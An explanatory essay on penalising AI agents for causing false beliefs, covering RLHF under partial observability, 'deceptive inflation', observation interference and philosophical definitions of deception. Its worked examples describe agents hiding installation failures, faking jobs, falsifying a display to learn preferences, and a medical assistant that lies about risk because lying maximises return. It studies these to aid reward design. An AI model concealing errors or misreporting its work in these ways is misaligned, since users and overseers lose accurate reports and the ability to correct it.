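# Penalising an AI agent for causing false beliefs: reward design with explicit models of human belief

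## Agents, returns and human beliefs

An AI agent is a program that takes a series of actions on somebody's behalf, such as typing commands, sending messages and moving files. The person it works for seldom sees every action. She reads a log or a summary, forms a belief about what happened, and then acts on that belief or uses it to grade the agent. The agent's actions can cause that belief to be false. One proposed remedy is to penalise the agent for causing false beliefs. A designer writes down a model of how the person's observations turn into beliefs, compares the modelled beliefs with what actually happened, and reduces the agent's reward when the agent has made them less accurate. The proposal is based on reinforcement learning and game theory, and it also involves a long-standing philosophical disagreement about what deception is.

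*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) isolates the problem in a small example. An agent has to install graphics drivers on a user's computer and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The CUDA installation may fail. The agent can run it normally, so that the log records success or failure, or add a few characters to the command that discard any error messages, so that the log records only success. The agent can also stop after installing the drivers. If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the user cannot tell whether the agent never tried to install it, or tried, failed and hid the error.

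### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning describes such a case with a handful of terms. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one step, for instance "drivers working, CUDA failed, error suppressed". A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. A *reward* is a number that expresses how good a state is by the user's own values, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole course of events:

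G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

Here s₀, s₁, … are the successive states, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Lang and colleagues set γ to 1 in the installation example. The reward is 1 for working drivers, 10 for working CUDA, −5 for a failure that shows in the log and −5 − r for a hidden one, where r is the user's extra dislike of having a failure hidden from them. With r = 1, the return is 11 for a successful run, −4 for a logged failure, −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for stopping after the drivers.

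Returns depend partly on chance, so the value of a policy π is its average return, J(π). If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that always tries to install it and logs the result averages 3.5. One that always tries and suppresses errors averages 3, and one that stops early gets 1. The first agent is best for the user.

### Observations and beliefs

An *observation* is what the person sees of a state, here the log. A *belief* is the set of probabilities she assigns to the possible states, or courses of events, after seeing the observation. *Partial observability* means that the observations leave out things that matter.

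Bayes' rule is the standard account of how an observation should change a belief. Suppose that before opening the log, the user gives probability 0.5 to the agent having stopped after the drivers, 0.3 to an ordinary attempt and 0.2 to an attempt with errors suppressed. She then finds nothing about CUDA in the log, so she multiplies each probability by the chance of that result. If the agent stopped, the log never contains anything about CUDA, which gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. An ordinary attempt always leaves an entry, which gives 0. A suppressed attempt leaves no entry when it fails, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Dividing by the total, 0.6, she gets a probability of 1/6 that the agent hid a failure and 5/6 that it never tried. If the agent did hide a failure, her belief is now largely false even though she reasoned correctly.

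The user's conclusion depends heavily on what she assumed about the agent. A warier user who began with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 would, after seeing the same silent log, assign a probability of 0.75 to a hidden failure. A user who knew that this agent always tries and always suppresses errors would be certain of a hidden failure. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that a person who knows the agent's policy and how the environment works can form calibrated beliefs (things she thinks 70 per cent likely happen 70 per cent of the time) even while the agent withholds evidence. They call the withholding "interference" rather than "deception" because it leaves her less certain but still calibrated. Real users rarely know an agent's policy. Lang and colleagues allow the belief to be any assignment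 of probabilities, which leaves room for people who reason badly.

### Learning what the person wants

No designer can write out a user's values in full, so agents usually learn them. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers have used on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, a person looks at two courses of events and picks the better one. An algorithm fits a reward function to many such choices, and further training searches for the policy with the highest return under that function. The usual model of the chooser, Boltzmann rationality, gives the first option a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂))), where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two options and β sets how reliably she picks the better one. At β = 1, she picks an option whose return is higher by 2 about 88 per cent of the time. If she sees everything, enough choices determine the return of every course of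 events up to an added constant, which does not affect which policy is best. If she sees only the log, she compares the returns she believes the two options have.

An *assistance game* models the person as a player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows at the start. At each step both see the state, act, and receive the same reward. The robot gains by learning what the human wants and the human gains by teaching it, though neither aim is written into the game. Emmons and colleagues study the version in which each player has only partial observations. They treat RLHF as one way of playing it, in which the human can only choose between two sequences of events. Giving the human other actions changes the incentives. In one of their examples, logging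 starts switched off, CUDA again installs half the time, and the user must then decide whether to run an experiment that gives a reward of 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it is not. Without a log, her best choice is not to run the experiment, for a reward of 0. With a log, she runs it only if the installation succeeded, for an average reward of 0.5, so the best assistant switches logging on.

### Two readings of "the human's expected return"

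A designer who wants to maximise "the human's expected return" may mean either of two quantities. The *true return* measures what actually happened by the person's own values, and its average is the return she can in fact expect. The *estimated return* is the return she believes the agent achieved, judging from what she could see. Scott Emmons, a co-author of both the 2024 papers, makes the same distinction between how good the world is and how good the human thinks it is in Daniel Filan's interview *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*.

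The silent log shows how far apart the two can be. The first user above puts 5/6 on a return of 1 and 1/6 on a return of −5, so her estimate is 0. If the agent hid a failure, the true return is −5. Now let the agent always try with errors suppressed, while she goes on reading silence as before:

| Policy | Average true return | Average estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA, log everything | 3.5 | 3.5 |
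| Try CUDA, suppress errors | 3 | 5.5 |

Each reading creates a problem. If the agent's reward is the true return, the user's beliefs matter to the agent only where they affect what happens. In the table, it prefers logging only because r penalises this one trick. If r were 0, both policies would have a true return of 3.5, and the agent would have no reason to choose the one that leaves her correctly informed. Using the estimated return as the reward is worse, because the agent gets 2 more by hiding its failures, and training will push it to do so.

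Bad reasoning is one source of the gap between the two quantities. But Emmons tells Filan that good reasoning would not always close it, because if the agent works in a room with no camera, even a perfect reasoner lacks the evidence to say how good a particular outcome was. Lang and colleagues show, however, that the two averages are equal when the person knows the exact policy and reasons by Bayes' rule about the true environment, a case they call unrealistic.

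### Lies, misleading truths and omissions

A person can hold a false belief without anyone having caused it. The other terms describe conduct. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of a *lie* as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that she believe it. The statement can be true, and the listener need not believe it. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, believing this to be untrue. By this definition he lies, even though the comrade turns out to be there.

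A *misleading truth*, or palter, is a true statement used to mislead. For example, Mary is asked whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week and replies that he has been ill for a fortnight. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. An *omission* involves no statement, so it cannot be a lie on the traditional definition, but it can still deceive. *Deception* does not require a false statement, or any statement at all, but someone must acquire or keep a false belief as a result.

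The installation agent could report that CUDA is installed when it is not, report accurately that the drivers work and that the log contains no errors, or leave the failure out of its summary. It could also conceal the failure without making a statement, by discarding the error message. A rule against false statements would prohibit only the false report, which is a good reason to consider what the user ends up believing as well as what the agent says.

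Philosophers also disagree about whether causing ignorance counts as deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count it as deception to keep someone from acquiring a true belief, for example by hiding part of the newspaper. Mahon's Stanford Encyclopedia entry sets out the objection that not knowing the capital of Estonia differs from thinking it is Riga. When beliefs are probabilities, this difference is one of degree. A user who gives the wrong answer a probability of 50 per cent is unsure, while one who gives it 5/6 is mostly wrong. How to score these beliefs depends on the measure of falsity.

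### Whether deception must be intended

The dictionary definition of "deceive" is to cause someone to believe what is false. Mahon thinks this is too broad. Under this definition, a white object deceives people when it looks red in a certain light, and Steffi deceives Paul when she tells him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he expects it to be about C. S. Lewis. Mahon and Thomas Carson both hold that deception must be intentional, and Carson uses "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent. Mahon adds that the deceiver must work by producing evidence, so drugging someone into a false belief would not count. Chisholm and Feehan accept unintentional deception. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) takes a position in between, defining behaviour as deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. This definition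 excludes accidents but includes the many animals and plants that deceive yet cannot form intentions.

Much of the work on AI also defines deception without requiring the system to have beliefs or goals. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of "some outcome other than the truth". "Systematic" excludes stray errors, and the second half ties the pattern to whatever the system's training or operation promotes. The paper's best-known case is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England to defend it there. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) also defines deception without referring to the system's beliefs or intentions. Part of its test is whether the target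 would have behaved differently had she observed the truth. The test covers falsehoods, omissions and even blocking access to facts that the agent itself does not know.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) takes the opposing view that an agent deceives only if it misleads another while privately holding accurate beliefs. This definition is closer to ordinary usage but hard to apply. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context easily alters what a language model seems to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

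The right definition depends on what it is for. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) finds Park and colleagues' version useful for classifying risks but too coarse for explaining why a model chose its behaviour. Someone designing a reward is mostly concerned with classifying risks, since the user who runs her experiment without CUDA loses 2 whatever went on inside the agent. Trial and error can also teach an agent to hide errors without representing anyone's mind, because silent logs earned better grades. Emmons tells Filan that he and his co-authors deliberately left the agent's inner processes out of their definition, with this kind of learning in mind.

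A problem with judging deception only by its effects comes up in the same conversation. If an agent opens the refrigerator and the user somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house, an innocent act counts as deceptive, and the agent looks more deceptive the worse the user reasons. Emmons replies that training would favour opening the refrigerator only if doing so won approval, so the definition fits best when applied to policies produced by such training. That seems right for explaining a learned habit, but it helps less with a penalty on single acts, where the designer still has to decide which of the user's mistakes the agent should be penalised for.

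## Why a reward for good outcomes does not protect the human's beliefs

If a designer manages to reward the agent with the true return, the user's beliefs alone cannot raise its score. The agent then gains nothing by making failed work look successful, but it has no incentive to keep her informed either, unless what she knows affects what happens.

### The indifference argument

The tie at 3.5 between logging and suppressing errors, when r = 0, does not depend on the numbers in the installation example. Take any two policies, π₁ and π₂, that produce the same events with the same probabilities and differ only in what reaches the user's screen. If the reward depends only on the events, and she does nothing further that affects them, then

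J(π₁) = J(π₂)

whatever she ends up believing. She could be right about everything under π₁ and wrong about everything under π₂.

A very small penalty for logging breaks the tie. Suppose that writing a readable log takes some computing time and that the reward function subtracts 0.01 for it. Logging then earns 3.49 on average and silence earns 3.5, so the best policy is silence. A penalty of a millionth would have the same effect on an ideal optimiser. Real training is less exact and may never respond to such a small difference, so the agent's earlier habits, rather than the reward, may determine whether the user gets a log.

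We can make the same point with causal influence diagrams, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use in *Agent Incentives* to represent decision problems. The diagrams have nodes for the agent's decision, the utility it maximises and the other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from its decision to its utility. In one of their examples, a recommender system chooses posts, the posts affect a user's opinions, and posts and opinions together determine how often she clicks. An earlier paper on the same framework, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), gives a rough test for such cases. To apply it here, we keep the posts fixed, replace the user's opinions with those she would have formed after seeing different posts, and check whether her clicks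 change. If they do, the system can gain by shifting her opinions, although its designers asked only for clicks.

In the installation example, an arrow runs from the log to the user's belief, but no arrow leaves the belief as long as she does nothing further. The agent therefore has no incentive to make her belief false or to correct it, and any false belief is a by-product. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome is instrumental in achieving utility. On that account, the silent agent does not mislead anyone intentionally, so a rule against intentional deception would not cover its behaviour.

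### Beliefs as means to a return

People usually do act on what they believe, and this adds the missing arrow. In the example by Emmons and colleagues in which logging starts switched off, switching it on raised the user's average reward from 0 to 0.5, because the log told her whether to run her experiment. Let p be the probability she gives to CUDA working. Running the experiment is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

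and not running it is worth 0, so she should run it only if p is above 2/3. Without a log p is 1/2, which is too low. With a log, p becomes either 1 or 0.

The gain of 0.5 is the *value of information* of the log. Because the assistant shares the user's reward, the log is worth the same to the assistant, which will switch logging on if doing so reduces the reward by less than 0.5. If logging reduced the reward by 0.6, the assistant would leave it off and the user would remain uninformed.

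The log's value depends on the decision she faces at least as much as on how little she knows. If running the experiment without CUDA lost her only 0.5 instead of 2, she would run it without the log for an average of 0.25, and the log would add just 0.25. If it lost her nothing, she would run it anyway and the log would add nothing, though she would be as ignorant as before. A false belief can raise the log's value. A user who wrongly felt certain that CUDA had installed would run the original experiment, with its loss of 2, every time and average −0.5, so the log would be worth 1 to her.

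So a reward for good outcomes does give some protection, but only to beliefs that influence an action that affects the reward. If the user then tells a colleague that the machine is ready, and nothing in the reward depends on the colleague's plans, the agent has no reason to prevent the mistake. The new arrow also doesn't favour true beliefs as such, because the agent gains from whatever belief leads to the best action. A standard result about information implies that, for an ideal decision-maker, this is usually an accurate belief.

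### Why information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker

Let b be a person's belief, with b(x) the probability she gives to state x, and let u(a, x) be the payoff of action a in that state. If she chooses well, the value of facing the decision with belief b is

v(b) = maxₐ Σₓ b(x) u(a, x)

For any one action, the sum is linear in b. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) points out that v is then the maximum of several linear functions and so is convex, meaning that its graph never bends downwards. If she updates by Bayes' rule, her possible beliefs after a message average out to her belief before it. The average of a convex function over several points is at least its value at their average, so the message cannot lower the expected value of her decision. In the CUDA case, v is the larger of 0 and 3p − 2. The average of v(0) and v(1) is 0.5, while v(1/2) is 0. Less formally,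 she can always act as she would have without the message.

This guarantee assumes that she uses the message correctly. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that when a person's way of deciding is constrained or mistaken, a signal's value under optimal use is only an upper bound on what she gains from it. The guarantee also assumes that the message does not discourage her from looking for more information. Chen and colleagues construct a medical decision in which the patient is at low risk (probability 0.3), unsuited to the treatment (0.6) or severely ill (0.1), and treatment is worth 1, −3 or 3 respectively. Treating without any tests would average −1.2. Without AI advice, the clinician pays for some diagnostic information before deciding. Accurate advice from an AI can shift her beliefs far enough towards one answer that she stops testing, and the average quality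 of the final decision then falls, ignoring the cost of the tests. Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when there are only two possible states.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which an attacker and a defender both trust the same AI. The AI can help the defender without helping the attacker by revealing part of what it knows, but not by revealing all of it.

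The guarantee largely holds when the assistant shares the user's reward. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study a game in which an assistant can act at once, switch itself off or wait for the human's approval. They prove that giving either player better information, or letting the two exchange more messages, never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies. However, a well-meaning assistant can still have a reason to hide something.

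### Hiding evidence to pass on private knowledge

In the *partially observable assistance game* of Emmons and colleagues, each player has observations that the other may not see. The shared reward is R(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ and aᴬ are the two players' actions and θ stands for the human's values. A pair of policies is optimal if no other pair has a higher expected return.

In such a game, an assistant's action is *observation-interfering* if another action would have had the same effect on the state and the reward but given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone who had only the first could produce the second by removing detail or adding noise, without knowing the state. Discarding an error message is observation-interfering when it doesn't change the reward, because anyone who has the full log can delete the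 message from it.

If the assistant sees nothing that the human doesn't, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions. This can fail when the assistant has private knowledge. Suppose the user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. There are ten versions, some are available, and only some of the available ones work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones work, but she doesn't. Its only possible action is to remove versions from the list before she sees it. She then installs a version from the list, and the reward is 1 if it works and 0 if not. The assistant has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to edit the list, and all but one of them interfere. The best policy is to delete every incompatible version, so that any version she installs will work, and every optimal pair of policies in this game involves interference.

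The user has lost information about which versions are available, but whether she has lost information overall depends on whether she knows the assistant's policy. If she does, the shortened list shows her which versions are compatible, which the full list could not. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. Under this definition, a policy interferes if another policy with the same effects on state and reward would have left the user better informed, given that she knows which policy the assistant follows. Filtering the list is interference under the definition for single actions but not under this one.

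The second definition also covers some omissions. If the assistant knows that a door is locked, visibly trying the handle would show the user this without changing anything else, so not trying it counts as interference.

For whole policies, every such game has an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy does not interfere. The proof replaces an interfering policy with a more informative one. The human can act as if she did not have the extra information, so her actions and the return stay the same. This extends the theorem about single decision-makers to a cooperating pair, but it requires a human who can adapt her policy to the assistant's.

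A user who knows the agent's policy stays calibrated, which is why the term is "interference" and not "deception". A more trusting user can take the filtered list at face value and still do as well as possible, but she will falsely believe that the deleted versions are unavailable. This belief does her no harm, but a penalty on all her false beliefs would still discourage the agent from filtering the list.

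The assistant could remedy this by labelling the list "compatible versions only". Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant can send the human unlimited messages, some optimal pair of policies avoids interfering actions. They still expect the problem to persist in assistants that can write to their users, because real messages take time to read and people misunderstand them.

### Hiding evidence to learn what the user prefers

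The user may also know things the assistant needs to know. In another example, she picks one of two computers on a cluster to run a job. Some machines are built around graphics chips and some around ordinary processors, made by either Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about the type of machine and only a little about the make of processor, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later it has to choose a machine for her, and it receives a reward of 10 for the type she favours and 0 for the other.

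Sometimes both machines on offer have ordinary processors. If the user sees this, she picks her favourite make, and the assistant learns nothing about which type she prefers. If the assistant changes the display so that one machine appears to have graphics chips, her choice reveals this preference. If she is equally likely to prefer either type, the assistant's later choice yields an average reward of 5 without this knowledge and 10 with it, while she loses at most 1 on the first job. The assistant's best response to a user who simply picks what she likes is therefore to falsify the display, which interferes at both levels.

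In principle, the user could solve this honestly by adopting a code in which choosing the first machine means "I prefer graphics chips", whatever is on offer, but no real user would do this unprompted. Interference is also unnecessary if the user and the assistant can send each other messages, so the natural response is that the assistant should just ask. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking before each of many decisions would be a burden. That explains why an agent might prefer interference, but it hardly makes interference acceptable. Of their examples, this is the one most people would call deception, because a user who doesn't know the policy ends up believing in a machine that isn't there.

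### Hiding evidence to prevent mistakes

The last motive can arise even when neither side has private knowledge, as long as the person sometimes chooses badly. Suppose a user has to run a command with one of two flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, so 4 on average. The assistant can show her a short summary, which identifies the better flag, or the full manual page, which also shows how much better it is. She chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so she makes more mistakes when she thinks the flags are closer in value.

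| What she sees | Apparent difference | Chance of the better flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Full page, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Full page, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |

When she sees the full page, the two cases average 3.86, slightly less than the 3.93 from the summary, so the best assistant shows her the summary. She becomes careless when she learns that little is at stake, and her improvement in the other case is too small to make up for it.

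The gain is only 0.07, and it depends on β. Below a β of about 0.8, her choices are so erratic that the full page does better, because a difference of 7 steadies her more than a difference of 4. Emmons and colleagues prove that the extra information never hurts when β is small enough. When β is large, it does hurt if it concerns only how much better the best option is and never which option is best. (The printed proposition has its inequality the wrong way round, but its proof supports this reading.) They also suggest that people are more likely to misread a long page. That may well be true, but the model doesn't include length, and all the errors in it come from differences that look small.

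A simulation by the same group combines human error with private knowledge. A human chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1. She sees the first number for every product. The assistant sees the second number for two of them and can hide products from her. When β is 0.01, she chooses almost at random, and the assistant does best by hiding four products, which makes the choice for her. For a completely random chooser, this raises the average payoff from 1 to about 1.21. As she becomes more rational, she makes better use of the numbers she sees, so hiding products loses more value and the best number to hide falls. An assistant with no private observations does best by hiding nothing.

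People also fail to draw conclusions from an assistant's behaviour. In the off-switch game, a request for approval is evidence about the program, since the assistant might ask only about programs it has found to be safe on older machines. Garber and colleagues consider a human who ignores this evidence and judges only from her own observations. Telling her more can then lower the payoff. For example, if she learns that her machine is old, she may refuse a program because most programs crash on old machines, even though the assistant would not have asked about a program that crashes on them. An assistant that could choose what such a person sees may have an incentive to show her less.

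### A false belief that helps

Most of these agents withhold true information, but an agent that maximises true return can also have a reason to state something false. Suppose a medical assistant advises a patient about a treatment that would be worth +5 to her after accounting for its risks. The chance of a serious complication is 2 per cent, and she will refuse unless she hears that it is under 1 per cent. If the assistant gives the true figure, she refuses and the return is 0. If it says the chance is under 1 per cent, she accepts and the return is 5. The best policy is therefore to lie, and the whole gain depends on her false belief.

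This does not contradict the theorem about information, because the patient is not choosing well by her own values. Suppose treatment without complications is worth 7 to her and treatment with a complication is worth −93. At a 2 per cent risk, the expected value of treatment is 0.98 × 7 − 0.02 × 93 = 5. She would benefit at any risk below 7 per cent, so her cut-off of 1 per cent is far too cautious.

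But her refusal has another possible explanation. Perhaps 1 per cent really is the point at which the treatment stops being worth it to her. In that case a complication must be worth about −693, and at a risk of 2 per cent the treatment is worth −7. The assistant cannot observe which is true. Let q be the probability that the cut-off reflects her values. Lying is then worth

5(1 − q) − 7q = 5 − 12q

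which is positive whenever q is below 5/12, or about 42 per cent. Compared with simply giving the true figure and accepting her refusal, an agent that maximises expected return would lie even with a 40 per cent chance that the lie does her serious harm.

The assistant could instead give the true figure and explain why her cut-off looks too strict. Suppose this persuades her with probability s if she is mistaken. If the cut-off reflects her values, she declines and loses nothing. Honest explanation is then worth 5s(1 − q). With q at 0.2, this is more than lying is worth if s is above 0.65. With q at 0, lying is worth more unless explanation is certain to work. An assistant that is unsure of the patient's values therefore has some reason to leave the decision to her, but it has less reason to do so as it grows more confident about them.

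The agent has another reason to be honest if it will need the human's trust later. She may discover a lie and then ignore good advice, and the expected loss from this counts against lying. This restrains the agent only to the extent that she is likely to find out, and partial observability reduces that chance.

### Whether the false belief is bad in itself

One could argue that a false belief does harm only through its effects. The return is supposed to measure outcomes by the patient's own values, so if she minds being misled, the reward function should include that, just as r represents the installation user's dislike of hidden failures. The treatment obtained by lying would then be worth less than 5 to her. On this view, a separate penalty either counts the same harm twice or penalises the agent for something the person does not mind. The trusting user of the filtered list is no worse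 off for her mistake, and someone whose friends are planning a surprise party is usually glad afterwards to have been wrong.

The opposing view is that the patient agreed to a risk of under 1 per cent and got one of 2 per cent, so she never made the decision that the assistant acted on, and a good result does not change that. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to one another. On his account, a statement is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. If those conditions include knowing the true risk, the false figure is deceptive in either version of the case, but it is manipulative only if she would still refuse on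 reflection. The difference between a return of 5 and a return of 0 does not reflect any of this unless someone writes it into the reward.

A designer can justify a separate penalty for false beliefs without settling that dispute. The +5 is an estimate of what the patient values, and the agent may have it wrong. If she knows the true risk, she can refuse when the estimate is wrong, but the lie removes that check when she needs it. This argument supports protecting the beliefs that would let a person catch the agent's mistakes, and it barely applies to the surprise party. The drawback is that some patients will hear the true figure and refuse a treatment that would have done them good.

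## Why a reward for the human's estimate pays for false beliefs

Designers can rarely give an agent the true return as its reward. They usually rely on a person's judgement of the agent's work, which she bases on a log. Lang and colleagues show that RLHF on such judgements maximises the estimated return. In the installation example, suppressing errors scored higher on this measure.

### From comparisons to estimated return

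The derivation changes one thing in the usual model of RLHF. The person still has a fixed reward function and still compares two courses of events by the Boltzmann rule, but now she sees only observations. Write h for a whole course of events, or history, O(h) for what she sees of it, and B(h′ | O(h)) for the probability she then gives to the history having been h′. The value she puts on what she sees is

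G_obs(h) = Σ B(h′ | O(h)) G(h′)

where the sum runs over all histories h′. This is the estimated return of h. Two histories that leave the same log have the same estimated return, however much they differ in fact.

Faced with h₁ and h₂, she picks the first with a probability P that depends on G_obs(h₁) − G_obs(h₂). Standard RLHF assumes that P depends on the difference in true returns, G(h₁) − G(h₂), and solves the Boltzmann formula backwards to find it:

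difference in return = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P))

Because her choices came from her estimates, this calculation gives the difference between the estimates. Repeating it for every history against the same alternative produces a learned return equal to G_obs plus a constant.

The first user in the installation example values a silent log at 0 and a logged failure at −4. At β = 1 she prefers the silent log 98.2 per cent of the time, and the algorithm infers that the events behind it were better by about 4 than those behind the logged failure. If the agent had hidden a failure, they were actually worse by 1.

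Further training looks for the policy with the highest average learned return, J_obs(π). Lang and colleagues' proposition is that, with unlimited comparisons and deterministic observations (the same events always leave the same log), a policy is optimal according to RLHF if it maximises J_obs. They assume that the agent sees the full state, and that the learned function can score whole histories freely, because G_obs is not always a sum of rewards for single states. The backward calculation fails when observations are random, because the choice probabilities are then averages over several possible logs.

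The person cannot always prevent this by choosing more cleverly, as a small counterexample in the same paper shows. I have added numbers to it here. An agent can do a job properly, fake it or decline it. A proper job is worth 10 and a faked one −5, and the two look the same to the person. Declining is worth 0, and she can see it. One attempt in ten at a proper job falls through and looks like declining. Her feedback can only rank "looks done" against "looks declined". If "looks done" ranks higher, faking is the best policy under the learned reward, because a faked job always looks done. If it ranks lower, the agent declines. No ranking makes the agent prefer to attempt the proper job, although an attempt is worth 9 on average.

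### Overestimation, underestimation and two kinds of fault

A person's estimate of a history can be too high or too low. The *overestimation error* and the *underestimation error* measure the two separately:

E⁺(h) = max(0, G_obs(h) − G(h))

E⁻(h) = max(0, G(h) − G_obs(h))

If the user values the silent log at 0 and the agent hid a failure, the true return is −5 and she overestimates by 5. If the agent stopped after the drivers, the true return is 1 and she underestimates by 1. Averaging the overestimates and underestimates over the histories that a policy π produces gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π), respectively.

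An agent whose reward is the estimate can gain by raising the first error or by lowering the second. Raising the first misleads the person. Lowering the second informs her, which is welcome unless it costs more than it is worth. Lang and colleagues define a fault of each kind relative to a reference policy π_ref:

- *Deceptive inflation*: Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref).
- *Overjustification*: Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref).

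Deceptive inflation is a mathematical version of Park and colleagues' definition of deception. The rise in overestimation represents the false beliefs, and the rise in estimated return represents the "outcome other than the truth". To illustrate overjustification, the paper describes a doctoral student who meets an adviser for an hour a week and needs only fifteen minutes to report on last week's work. If the student reports for the whole hour, the adviser learns more about that work, but they have no time to discuss what to do next.

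The reference policy in the theorem is the one with the highest true return. In the interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons uses the example of a phone book to explain this choice to Filan. Someone who has never seen page 79 doesn't know the names on it. An agent could leave her better informed by reading the book aloud, but hardly anyone would call it deceptive for not doing so. The definition avoids this problem by counting only errors about the return, and by comparing the agent with one that does the task well instead of one that teaches as much as possible. Filan points out that an agent can therefore cause false beliefs without counting as deceptive if the reference policy would cause more.

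### Why one of the two faults must appear

Let π* be a policy with the highest true return and π_obs one with the highest estimated return. Suppose that observations are deterministic and that neither policy maximises both returns. Lang and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that π_obs then shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

The proof takes a few lines. For any history, at most one of the two errors is above zero, so E⁺(h) − E⁻(h) = G_obs(h) − G(h). Averaging over the histories that a policy produces gives

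Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Compared with π*, the policy π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the right-hand side is larger for π_obs. The left-hand side must then be larger too, which means that

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0

At least one bracket is positive. If it is the first, overestimation has risen along with the estimated return, which is deceptive inflation. If it is the second, underestimation has fallen along with the true return, which is overjustification. (The closing paragraph of the printed proof reverses the inequality between J(π*) and J(π_obs), a slip that does not affect the result.)

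This proof does not depend on comparisons or reinforcement learning. RLHF matters here only because it produces a policy that maximises J_obs. Emmons tells Filan that the trade-off comes from maximising the human's belief about how good the world is, regardless of the algorithm used. He adds that he would want to double-check the maths, and the proof supports his claim. Filan suggests that people who kept whichever system looked best to them would face the same trade-off. Lang and colleagues extend the result to direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains a model on people's comparisons without first fitting a separate reward function.

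The algebra also works if π* is replaced by any reference policy with a higher true return and a lower estimated return than the trained policy. A designer who cannot find the optimal policy could therefore use a trusted earlier version of the agent, provided it meets both conditions.

The theorem puts no lower limit on the size of either fault, and the size of the human's error is a poor guide to how good a policy is. Suppose an agent has four options, worth 10, −100, 6 and 4. The first two look alike, and so do the last two. A person who thinks the two options in each pair are equally likely values the first pair at −45 and the second at 5. If the fourth option carries a slight extra risk, training leads the agent to the third. The agent then gives up 4 units of true return compared with the first option, yet the person underestimates its work, valuing it at 5 when it is worth 6. People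 can also overestimate the best policy, when they confuse its results with a better outcome that the agent cannot reliably achieve.

### How sceptical the user must be

The installation example shows when each fault appears. Let p be the chance that CUDA installs, and let p_H be the probability the user assigns to a hidden failure when the log shows the drivers but nothing about CUDA. As before, r is her extra dislike of a hidden failure. She values such a log at 1 − p_H(5 + r).

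Logging and suppressing errors lead to the same estimate when the installation succeeds. When it fails, the agent that logs gets −4 and the agent that suppresses errors gets the value of a silent log. The average advantage of suppressing is therefore

(1 − p)[5 − p_H(5 + r)]

which is positive as long as p_H is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1, the user must be more than 83 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure before hiding errors stops paying. Even the warier user in the earlier example, who put the probability at 75 per cent, would train an agent to hide them.

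The threshold is so high because silence could also mean that the agent never tried. The return is 5 higher if the agent never tried than after a logged failure, while a hidden failure is only r worse than a logged one, so a small chance that it never tried outweighs a large chance that it hid a failure. If she disliked concealment more, with r at 5 or 20, the threshold would fall to 50 or 20 per cent. The reliability of the installation affects only how much the agent gains, not the threshold.

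If r is 0, the threshold is 100 per cent. Logging and suppressing errors then have the same true return, so a reward for good outcomes favours neither. A reward for the estimate favours suppressing errors unless the user is certain that silence means failure. The theorem does not cover this case, because the agent that suppresses errors also has the highest true return. The definition still covers it, because both the overestimation and the estimated return are higher than under honest logging.

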